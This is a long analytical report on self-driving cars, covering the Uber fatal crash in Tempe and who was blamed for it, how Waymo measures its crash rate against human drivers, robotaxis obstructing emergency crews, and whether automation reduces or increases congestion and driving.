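Arizona law forbids pedestrians from crossing between adjacent intersections with traffic signals except in a marked crosswalk. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians on any roadway. The city ordinances that made jaywalking an offence in the 1920s divided responsibility in a similar way. Uber's software reflected only the pedestrian's duty, and in effect used a rule about where people should cross to predict where they would. Drivers soon learn not to make this mistake because they often see people cross elsewhere.

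People often die in places where the rule tells them not to cross. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted in a statement attached to the final report that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 per cent happen in the dark. These figures come from an NTSB study published six months after the crash, but the pattern was not new. A system meant to prevent road deaths assigned no goal to pedestrians in the situation where most of them are killed.

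The street's wide median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, but also signs prohibiting people from crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and the next was about half a mile to the south. After the crash, the city too treated pedestrians' behavior as the problem to correct, replacing the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and putting up more signs.

Uber, however, had foreseen the danger to jaywalkers. Its trainers taught operators to watch for them and used motorised dummies on a closed course. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. Uber relied on the human operator to avoid jaywalkers, who was also its main safeguard in any other emergency.

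Uber's crash log would not have alerted the company to the danger to pedestrians. It listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian. Near misses with jaywalkers would have been more informative. Operators were supposed to record on a tablet why they took over from the software, but the final report gives no count of takeovers for jaywalkers.

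### Whom the investigators and prosecutors held responsible

The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. It does name a probable cause, which in this case was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show, distracted her. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

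The NTSB then listed contributing factors. It found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with someone inside.

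The vision scientist Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He points out that the NTSB explained why anyone would lose vigilance after dozens of uneventful laps, then named the person who lost it as the cause. In his statement, Landsberg repeats the familiar claim that driver error is behind more than 90 per cent of crashes, which shows how natural this step can seem.

The first official accounts had favoured Uber more. According to Streetsblog California's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018), police described Herzberg as appearing "out of the shadows" and stressed that she was not in a crosswalk. A few nights later, a police officer driving the same car at five miles an hour could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The test makes the early description hard to defend, although the officer knew where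 to look.

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's office declined to prosecute Uber. In September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. Safety advocates complained that prosecutors had ignored her employer and the people who designed the car and the road, Streetsblog California reported in *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). Her lawyers argued that the grand jury had not heard critical information, according to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

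### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can serve a similar function in automated systems. When such a system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

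Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level they needed to know. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the harm came to light slowly and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident.

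Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Elish questions whether Uber should have created the operator's job, since decades of research show that people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over.

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits the prosecution better than the investigation. Vasquez was the only person who faced criminal charges, but the NTSB spent most of its analysis on Uber and the regulators. Vasquez also had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road, she could have stopped the car, and she was breaking a rule she had been taught. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame and set legal liability aside, so the outcome of Vasquez's case does not settle whether Elish is right. The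 concept does explain well how Uber could regard the problem of jaywalkers as covered, since its engineers did not have to solve it as long as somebody in the driver's seat was responsible for avoiding them.

### An immature system in a careless company

A simpler explanation, supported by a lot of evidence, is that Uber was testing unfinished software without enough precautions. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that the self-driving division had a technical safety team, but no operational safety department and no formal safety plan. Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended that staff *consistently* require software to pass offline and track tests before road testing, which suggests that they had not always done so.

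In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew in each test car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but Uber rarely checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

The strongest evidence is that Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reputation to protect, but the British testing firm Thatcham Research got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which system should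 take priority, and ran both together from December 2018.

Any one of several ordinary precautions would probably have saved Herzberg, whatever the engineers believed about crosswalks. The lack of these precautions explains most of the crash. The changing labels also fit this explanation, since software has difficulty recognising a person pushing a bicycle at night.

A lack of data does not explain what the software did with the labels, because Uber had recordings from thousands of trips. By September 2018 its engineers had a version that kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, this version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The developers seem to have started accounting for jaywalking once the problem was restated, as one would expect if their original framing had left it out. But Uber had planned some of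 the technical changes before the crash, and the NTSB does not say which. Nor does it explain why the engineers had left out mid-block crossing, so the framing is partly inferred from the software it is supposed to explain.

The two braking systems offer a better comparison because they were in the same car. Volvo's engineers had to stop the car from hitting somebody in front of it, which does not require knowing whether that person is allowed to be there. Uber's engineers had to plan a smooth drive through traffic, so they needed to predict where everyone was going, and they based those predictions on how people are supposed to use a street. This framing seems to have determined who would be hardest for the car to anticipate. Because Uber's precautions were weak, only Vasquez, the safety operator, was left to notice Elaine Herzberg.

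## Waymo's crash record and the harms it does not count

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now carries passengers in more than ten American cities. Its main argument to the public is that its cars crash less often than human drivers do. The evidence for this is now strong, and Waymo publishes more of it than its rivals do. But the industry made this argument years before it had the evidence, and relied on a government statistic that many people who quoted it misunderstood.

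### The 94 per cent figure

Waymo's *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) says that 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year and that 94 per cent of crashes involve human error. The 94 per cent figure comes from a survey that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, ran from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

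According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), investigators recorded how each vehicle was moving, the event that led to the first impact, and the *critical reason*, which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in a chain. They listed other contributing factors separately. Investigators normally assigned one critical reason to each crash, and they assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes and to vehicles and the environment in about 2 per cent each.

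This method was likely to point to drivers because they are usually the last to act before a crash. If a car comes over a hill on a wide, straight road that encourages speed, and the driver brakes too late for a queue of traffic on the other side, an investigator could list the hill and the road as associated factors, but the critical reason would probably be the driver's speed. The investigators also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many internal faults. NHTSA warned in its summary that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

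People repeated the number without the warning. The Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance on automated vehicles, which appears in Safe Home Alabama's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, called human error "the major factor" in 94 per cent of *fatal* crashes. According to NHTSA's manual for the data, the survey covered crashes in which at least one light vehicle needed towing, not only fatal ones. Streetsblog reported that Elaine Chao, then the transport secretary, told Fox Business in 2018 that 94 per cent of accidents happen because of human error. Automotive Fleet found that NHTSA's own website attributed 94 per cent of *serious* crashes to human error, in a section on the safety potential of automated vehicles. A Maine resident cited the figures to state legislators to oppose vehicle safety inspections, arguing that mechanical failure caused only 2 per cent of accidents.

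In January 2022 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and the Department of Transportation should stop using it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed it within days. In a Streetsblog interview, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy accepted that drivers bear some responsibility. She objected that the number let everyone else avoid responsibility, including road designers, engineers and regulators, and led people to think that nothing could be done. She added that once NHTSA had put it on its automated vehicles page, people in the industry used it to claim that their cars would simply fix the problem.

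Homendy did not offer a better percentage, and there may not be one. Most crashes have several causes, so the shares of different causes need not add up to 100. Even if driver error did cause 94 per cent of crashes, we could infer little about self-driving cars from that, because computers make mistakes of their own. NHTSA's list of driver errors includes false assumptions about what other people will do, which is roughly how Uber's software failed in Tempe. The only way to learn whether a computer crashes less often than a person is to let it drive a long way and count its crashes.

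### How Waymo makes the comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million *rider-only* miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars drive these miles with no one at the wheel and sometimes no one inside. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA has required operators to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, however slight.

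The *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, is harder to calculate. Waymo divides the number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes by the vehicle miles travelled in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven little without a human driver. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them.

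Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows how far its own car went but not how far the other driver did, so comparing its crash rate with the one per 200 miles would make its car look twice as dangerous as an equally safe human driver.

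Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, unlike the car makers' accident service of the 1920s. This makes its total harder to bias, and it includes crashes in which someone else hit a stationary Waymo car.

These are the rates per million miles up to June 2026, the newest that Waymo has published:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent lower |
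| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent lower |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If 841 is 82 per cent of the expected number, then the expected number is 841 ÷ 0.82, or about 1,026. Subtracting 841 leaves about 185 crashes that did happen. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives about 3.8 and 0.7 crashes per million miles, which matches the table. (With the unrounded reduction, 82.12 per cent, the totals are 1,024 and 183.)

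The same calculation for serious injuries, starting from 55 fewer crashes and a 94.8 per cent reduction, gives 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three is a small count, and with slightly worse luck the fleet could have had several more. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval around three events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even with 8.8 crashes the reduction would be about 85 per cent.

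Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, 93 per cent fewer than the 93 expected. The advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. These collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In September 2026 Waymo expressed the estimate as a number of people, writing that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury and that the data were "unequivocal". The figure cautiously assumes one injured person per crash. "Unequivocal" is too strong, because 841 is the difference between a count and a modeled number that depends on several adjustments. But the difference is so large that no plausible change to those adjustments would turn the estimated reduction in injuries into an increase.

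### What a rate per mile leaves out

A crash rate can fall while the number of people hurt rises. An earlier version of the same Waymo page, with data to December 2025, gave a rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles, or about 122 crashes. Six months later the rate had fallen to 0.67 and the total had risen to about 183. About seven of the additional crashes were in Atlanta, which Waymo had not previously included, but most came from driving more miles.

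Waymo asks people to look at crash rates because a growing fleet will have more crashes even as it improves. It is right that a higher total doesn't mean its cars are more dangerous. But the total matters to a hospital or a city council, and the two measures lead to the same conclusion only if Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven.

Because the human injury crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, Waymo's cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo understates its case when it argues that traffic would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel a reduction of more than 80 per cent in crashes. The calculation is different for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train. Homendy told Streetsblog that she was 18 times safer commuting by rail than by car. That passenger may well be less safe in a Waymo,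 but Waymo's comparison does not measure this because it only compares its cars with cars driven by people.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it includes them in its category of serious injury or worse and gives no separate figure. Human drivers in four of its cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, they would be in roughly six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, so one or two crashes would make a big difference to Waymo's rate.

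The benchmark also covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says this is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the status quo, and that nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. It has compared its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

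Waymo also leaves out of its comparison with human drivers any crash in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and a van hits the cyclist, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it doesn't count toward the injury rate. Waymo correctly argues that including these crashes would make the comparison unfair, because police databases also omit vehicles that nobody touched. As a result, harms that police forms don't record for human drivers are also missing from Waymo's crash record.

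### Outside checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars, rather than estimating, as Waymo does, how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name, and judged that 22 per cent would or might have been reported. Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles by the end of 2024.

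Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, and they ran into the back of other vehicles at a rate 91 per cent lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own research.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. For human drivers in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71.

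Much of the difference comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains another part. With that correction, the IIHS figure for human drivers rises to about 1.9, and Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 per cent lower instead of 90. This comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the suburbs are safer than the streets it drives on. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate under either benchmark, but the 90 per cent figure for San Francisco depends heavily on which area the benchmark covers.

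About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis had nobody inside, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers every company that files federal reports, estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags go off even when the car is empty. This is a good answer, because airbag deployments are also 82 per cent below the benchmark, and empty cars don't explain why there are so few crashes.

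Jang also found a weakness in the federal reports, in which operators describe their own crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other, using only the geometry of the contact. In 26 crashes, the report's coded fields showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model gave the same answer in only seven, because the operators' wording had influenced its answers. Some descriptions also left out facts that the coded fields contained, such as the presence of police. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the main result on rear-end crashes, which still showed that self-driving cars seldom hit the vehicle in front. Because the regulator sets those fields, outsiders can compare them with the operator's account.

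The system still depends on honest reporting. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a Waymo competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. In this report's terms, the harm was unreported until others exposed it.

Sceptics reasonably complain about access to crash data. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, notes that data on human crashes are easy to get, while data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could start, and they consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its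 miles voluntarily, but its competitors publish few or none, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

Waymo deserves credit for publishing crash data that others can check. Anyone can download its mileage by location and a list of the federal report numbers behind each of its totals, so a critic can redo the sums or dispute a particular crash. Human taxi and ride-hailing companies release nothing comparable. Because Waymo presents itself as the answer to road deaths, it had a strong reason to produce good crash data, and it did. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo (2026) quoted in its June update, thought the consistency of the results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

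### Ambulances, fire scenes and remote staff

Suppose a driverless car stops in a narrow street and an ambulance waits behind it for two minutes. If the patient dies, the hospital will record a heart attack. Nobody files a crash report because no vehicles touched, and the company's injury rate still falls slightly as its cars drive more miles.

In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise were getting in the way of fire crews, and local reporters published firefighters' accounts of particular incidents. City agencies objected to a wider rollout but had no power to license the cars. The California Public Utilities Commission did, and that August it allowed both companies to run paid driverless services around the clock.

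The city was at a disadvantage in this argument. Waymo could compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, while firefighters could only describe individual incidents. Nobody records how often human drivers block fire engines, and without that figure a company could treat each incident as an isolated fault that its engineers would fix.

In a letter to all developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, pointed out that human drivers who do this can face fines and even jail.

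The letter matters mainly because Morrison treated the blocked ambulance as a safety defect, which put it within the agency's main job. He wrote that when a car impedes an emergency vehicle, "it ceases to be a minor software anomaly". He called the failure a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He also wrote that a car that cannot deal safely with first responders is a danger to the general public.

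NHTSA was sympathetic to the industry. It opened the letter by praising automated vehicles for their potential "to reduce human error", and it boasted of cutting red tape. It asked developers to put resources into the problem immediately and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter imposed no fine or recall, though Morrison said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers. In a press release the same day, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency said it had begun work on national standards for how well automated vehicles perform and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

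Crash figures continued to dominate public discussion. The IIHS study came out two weeks after the letter, and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, publicised it in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). The association's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. This is sensible advice about crashes, since a single crash is little evidence of a crash rate. Applied to all harms, it would have hidden the problem with emergency crews, because people had recorded it only as single incidents. Waymo's next update, in September, reported injuries, serious injuries and crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but gave no count of blocked emergency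 vehicles.

The role of remote staff is similarly hard to see. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can contact a human agent. Waymo's safety page covers this under the question of whether the cars are really autonomous, where the company says they are and cites an independent audit. The page does not include how often the cars contact an agent or how long they wait for an answer. A city might care more about those numbers, since a car that stops to wait can block a street.

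Federal crash files give little information about the role of remote staff. The form has a field for the type of operator, but companies fill it in differently. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote", although both companies used remote staff. Jang found that selecting only "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. The field also does not distinguish a person who steers a car remotely from one who answers a query from its software. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two and to record who or what was in control just before impact.

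### Why the count stopped at crashes

Waymo's engineers did consider harms other than crashes. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, 2023), which covers the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, mentions the aim of making the car a good citizen of the road and says that evaluation "can extend beyond crash risk". Waymo's cars constantly record their surroundings, so the company could probably count how often one of them delayed a fire engine. People outside the company cannot tell whether this harm is unmeasured or measured but unreported.

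Waymo's interests are plausibly part of the reason it does not count blocked emergency vehicles. Missing data may be another, since its method needs a human rate to compare with and there isn't one for blocking ambulances. But the company has published a figure without a benchmark before. Waymo says on its page that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, and that no reliable human equivalent exists. Unlike that figure, a tally of blocked fire engines would not make Waymo look good, and it could have invited regulation.

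NHTSA, IIHS and Jang had nothing to gain from Waymo's success but also counted only crashes, so self-interest does not explain their choice. NHTSA wrote its reporting order around injuries, property damage and contact. IIHS followed it, as did Jang, who works from the same files. All of them inherited a definition of road safety that police forms and crash databases have used for decades. It worked well enough until there were vehicles that rarely hit anything but sometimes stop where they shouldn't. On this evidence, the shared definition explains the gap in the public record better than it explains why Waymo has said nothing about its own logs.

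Morrison's letter covered more kinds of harm but still treated harm as a matter of safety. A car that blocks an ambulance counts as a safety problem because somebody may die while the crew waits. If the same car holds up a bus, forty people may be late for work, but neither the police, the insurers nor the federal safety regulator has a reason to record it.

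## Self-driving cars as a cure for congestion

Companies also promote self-driving cars as a way to reduce traffic. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) lists this, alongside safety, as a selling point for a technology that has attracted at least $100 billion in investment. Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers, but nobody has comparable evidence that they relieve congestion.

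### From Futurama to robotaxis

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors carried visitors in moving chairs over Futurama, a huge model of America in 1960 designed by Norman Bel Geddes. Cars streamed along wide motorways while radio signals kept them a safe distance apart, and people in the cities walked on pavements raised above the traffic. Traffic engineers had complained since the 1920s that private cars wasted street space. With Futurama, General Motors replied that better roads and automatic control would make room for everybody's car.

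Norton's book *Autonorama* (2021) traces later versions of this promise. General Motors built a second Futurama for the 1964 fair. In the 1990s the federal government paid for research on automated highways, and in 1997 engineers near San Diego demonstrated a column of eight Buicks that drove themselves a few metres apart. Norton sees robotaxis as the latest version. He argues that the industry keeps offering technology as the cure for problems that car dependence created, which distracts cities from remedies they already have, such as better buses and safer places to walk. But earlier failures do not prove that the promise will fail again, because driverless cars, which were only models at Futurama, now carry paying passengers every day.

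The engineering case that self-driving cars could reduce congestion is reasonable but limited. If drivers pass a given point 1.8 seconds apart, a lane carries 3,600 ÷ 1.8 = 2,000 cars an hour. A computer that reacts faster could halve the gap and double the lane's capacity to 4,000. Computers could also drive more smoothly. Many jams start without an obstacle, when one driver brakes slightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder. In 2018 Raphael Stern and colleagues put more than 20 cars on a circular track, where these waves of braking formed every time, and damped them by controlling the speed of a single car. A self-driving taxi also would not need a downtown parking space if it left to collect another passenger.

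All of this would reduce delay if people made the same trips as before, but they would probably travel more because journeys would be faster or easier, an effect planners call *induced driving*. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that when American cities added motorway lanes, driving on them grew roughly in proportion. Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that automated cars could make traffic efficient enough for roads to carry twice as many cars, and that emissions might then rise even if the cars were electric. He adds that designers tend to regard effects on traffic as "out of scope".

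### Grading a junction

American engineers usually describe congestion with a grade called *level of service*, which runs from A to F. At a junction with traffic lights, the grade depends on the average delay per vehicle. Up to 10 seconds is an A, 20 to 35 a C, 35 to 55 a D, 55 to 80 an E, and anything longer an F. Many cities have treated D as the worst acceptable grade.

Suppose 1,000 cars carrying 1,200 people and 40 buses carrying 2,000 people pass through a junction in an hour. Everyone waits 30 seconds, so the grade is C. The city then turns one car lane into a bus lane and gives buses priority at the lights. Cars now wait 60 seconds and buses wait 10.

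- Average per vehicle: (1,000 × 60 + 40 × 10) ÷ 1,040 = 58 seconds, which is an E.
- Average per person: (1,200 × 60 + 2,000 × 10) ÷ 3,200 = 29 seconds, slightly less than before.

The junction has dropped two grades although the average traveller waits no longer. A cycle lane can score even worse, because it may lengthen the wait for cars and the calculation leaves out the cyclists who benefit. Engineers later devised separate grades for cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers, but planners mostly kept using the vehicle grade.

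Level of service also doesn't measure how far people have to travel. In a 2024 talk that appears in Shareable's *Urban Mobility for Human Autonomy with Peter Norton*, Norton described Jacob, who manages a bicycle shop in Newport Beach, California. Jacob cannot afford to live there and has no other way to get to work, so he drives 70 miles each way, which takes two and a half to three hours a day. If traffic on his route flowed perfectly, an engineer measuring delay would find no problem. Norton said that the average American drove about twice as far in 2016 as in 1966, and he objected to experts who attribute this to a preference for driving.

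### California's change of measure

The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to study the significant environmental effects of projects they carry out or approve, and to reduce them where feasible. For decades, agencies counted a worse level of service as one of those effects, so a cycle lane could count as environmental damage. Opponents of San Francisco's bicycle plan sued the city for skipping the full review, and a court order kept it from building new cycle lanes from 2006 until 2010.

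In 2013 California passed Senate Bill 743, under which car delay alone would no longer count as a significant environmental effect. The state's planning office chose vehicle miles travelled as the replacement measure, and the change took effect statewide in July 2020. Reviewers now assess how much driving a project will cause instead of how long drivers will wait.

| Project | Judged by level of service | Judged by vehicle miles travelled |
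|---|---|---|
| Bus or cycle lane in place of a car lane | Harm, because cars wait longer | Usually no harm, because some people can drive less |
| Flats beside a downtown station | Often a harm, because they add cars to busy junctions | Usually no harm, because residents drive little |
| Houses on farmland far from jobs | Often no harm, because nearby roads are empty | Usually a harm, because residents drive a long way |
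| Wider road | A remedy | A harm if it attracts more driving |

State guidance suggests that new housing should produce at least 15 per cent less driving per resident than the existing average. If people in a region drive an average of 20 miles a day, the threshold is 17. Flats whose residents would drive 12 miles pass, but houses whose residents would drive 35 fail. Agencies may still choose their own measure for road projects, although the state highway department adopted vehicle miles for its own projects.

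This is a good example of framing, rather than money, determining what people counted. City planners did not profit from treating cycle lanes as damage, and San Francisco wanted its cycle lanes. Data on driving distances existed before 2013, but agencies began using them in this way once the state restated the problem. The bill that restated it also sped up the review of a basketball arena in Sacramento, which gave legislators another reason to vote for it.

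### Households with a chauffeur

To find out whether people would drive more if their cars drove themselves, researchers mostly used to survey people and ask them to guess, Mustapha Harb recalled in Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*. Harb and his colleagues instead hired chauffeurs, who, like a self-driving car, could take over the driving and run errands alone.

In the pilot reported in *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free service over a week. They tracked each person's travel during that week and the weeks before and after. During the service week, participants travelled many more vehicle miles, made more evening trips and often sent the car out without them.

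Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. Thirty-four had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, so that the researchers could see whether the changes lasted. Vehicle miles rose by 60 per cent on average, and more than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. Some households sent the car home to avoid parking fees, which saved parking space but added traffic. Public transport trips fell by 70 per cent, cycling by 38 per cent and walking by 10 per cent.

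These figures are rough. Having a driver for a week is a novelty, and people may save up trips for it or go out because the ride is free. But a week is too short for anyone to move to a cheaper house 50 miles away, as they might if they could sleep on the way to work. The sample is also small, and the participants volunteered.

Retired people's vehicle miles rose the most, by 121 per cent. Older and disabled participants said they could travel at night, go further and stop planning around a bus timetable. Vehicle miles travelled is a poor guide here, because a retired woman's visit to her sister adds as much to the total as an empty car going home to avoid a parking fee. Harb and colleagues recommended discouraging or limiting empty trips, with allowances for the people who would benefit most.

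Partial automation may already be leading people to drive more. Researchers writing in Trellis found that people who used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove nearly 5,000 more miles a year on average than those who did not. People who drive long distances may be keener to use it, but in interviews, 36 drivers of partially automated cars generally said that the added comfort led them to take more long trips and made them more willing to sit in traffic.

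### Empty robotaxis

The California Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage in three categories: waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (May 2026) added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. Its cars drove 86.3 million miles in the state and had a passenger for about 54 per cent of them. The share began at 36 per cent and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Earlier research estimated that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40 per cent of their miles without a fare, so on this measure robotaxis are about as inefficient.

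The transport writer David Zipper told Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim explained to Smith that Uber and Lyft drivers start from homes spread around a city, while robotaxis start from a depot. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run electric fleets, reports that Waymo has served San Francisco mainly from one depot in the southeast of its service area. Cars have to return there to charge.

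The share of empty miles has since risen. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, 47.9 per cent of them without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Total mileage grew by 18 per cent while rides fell by 3 per cent, and more than four million of the roughly five million additional miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for expansion, but the data are not enough to confirm either explanation.

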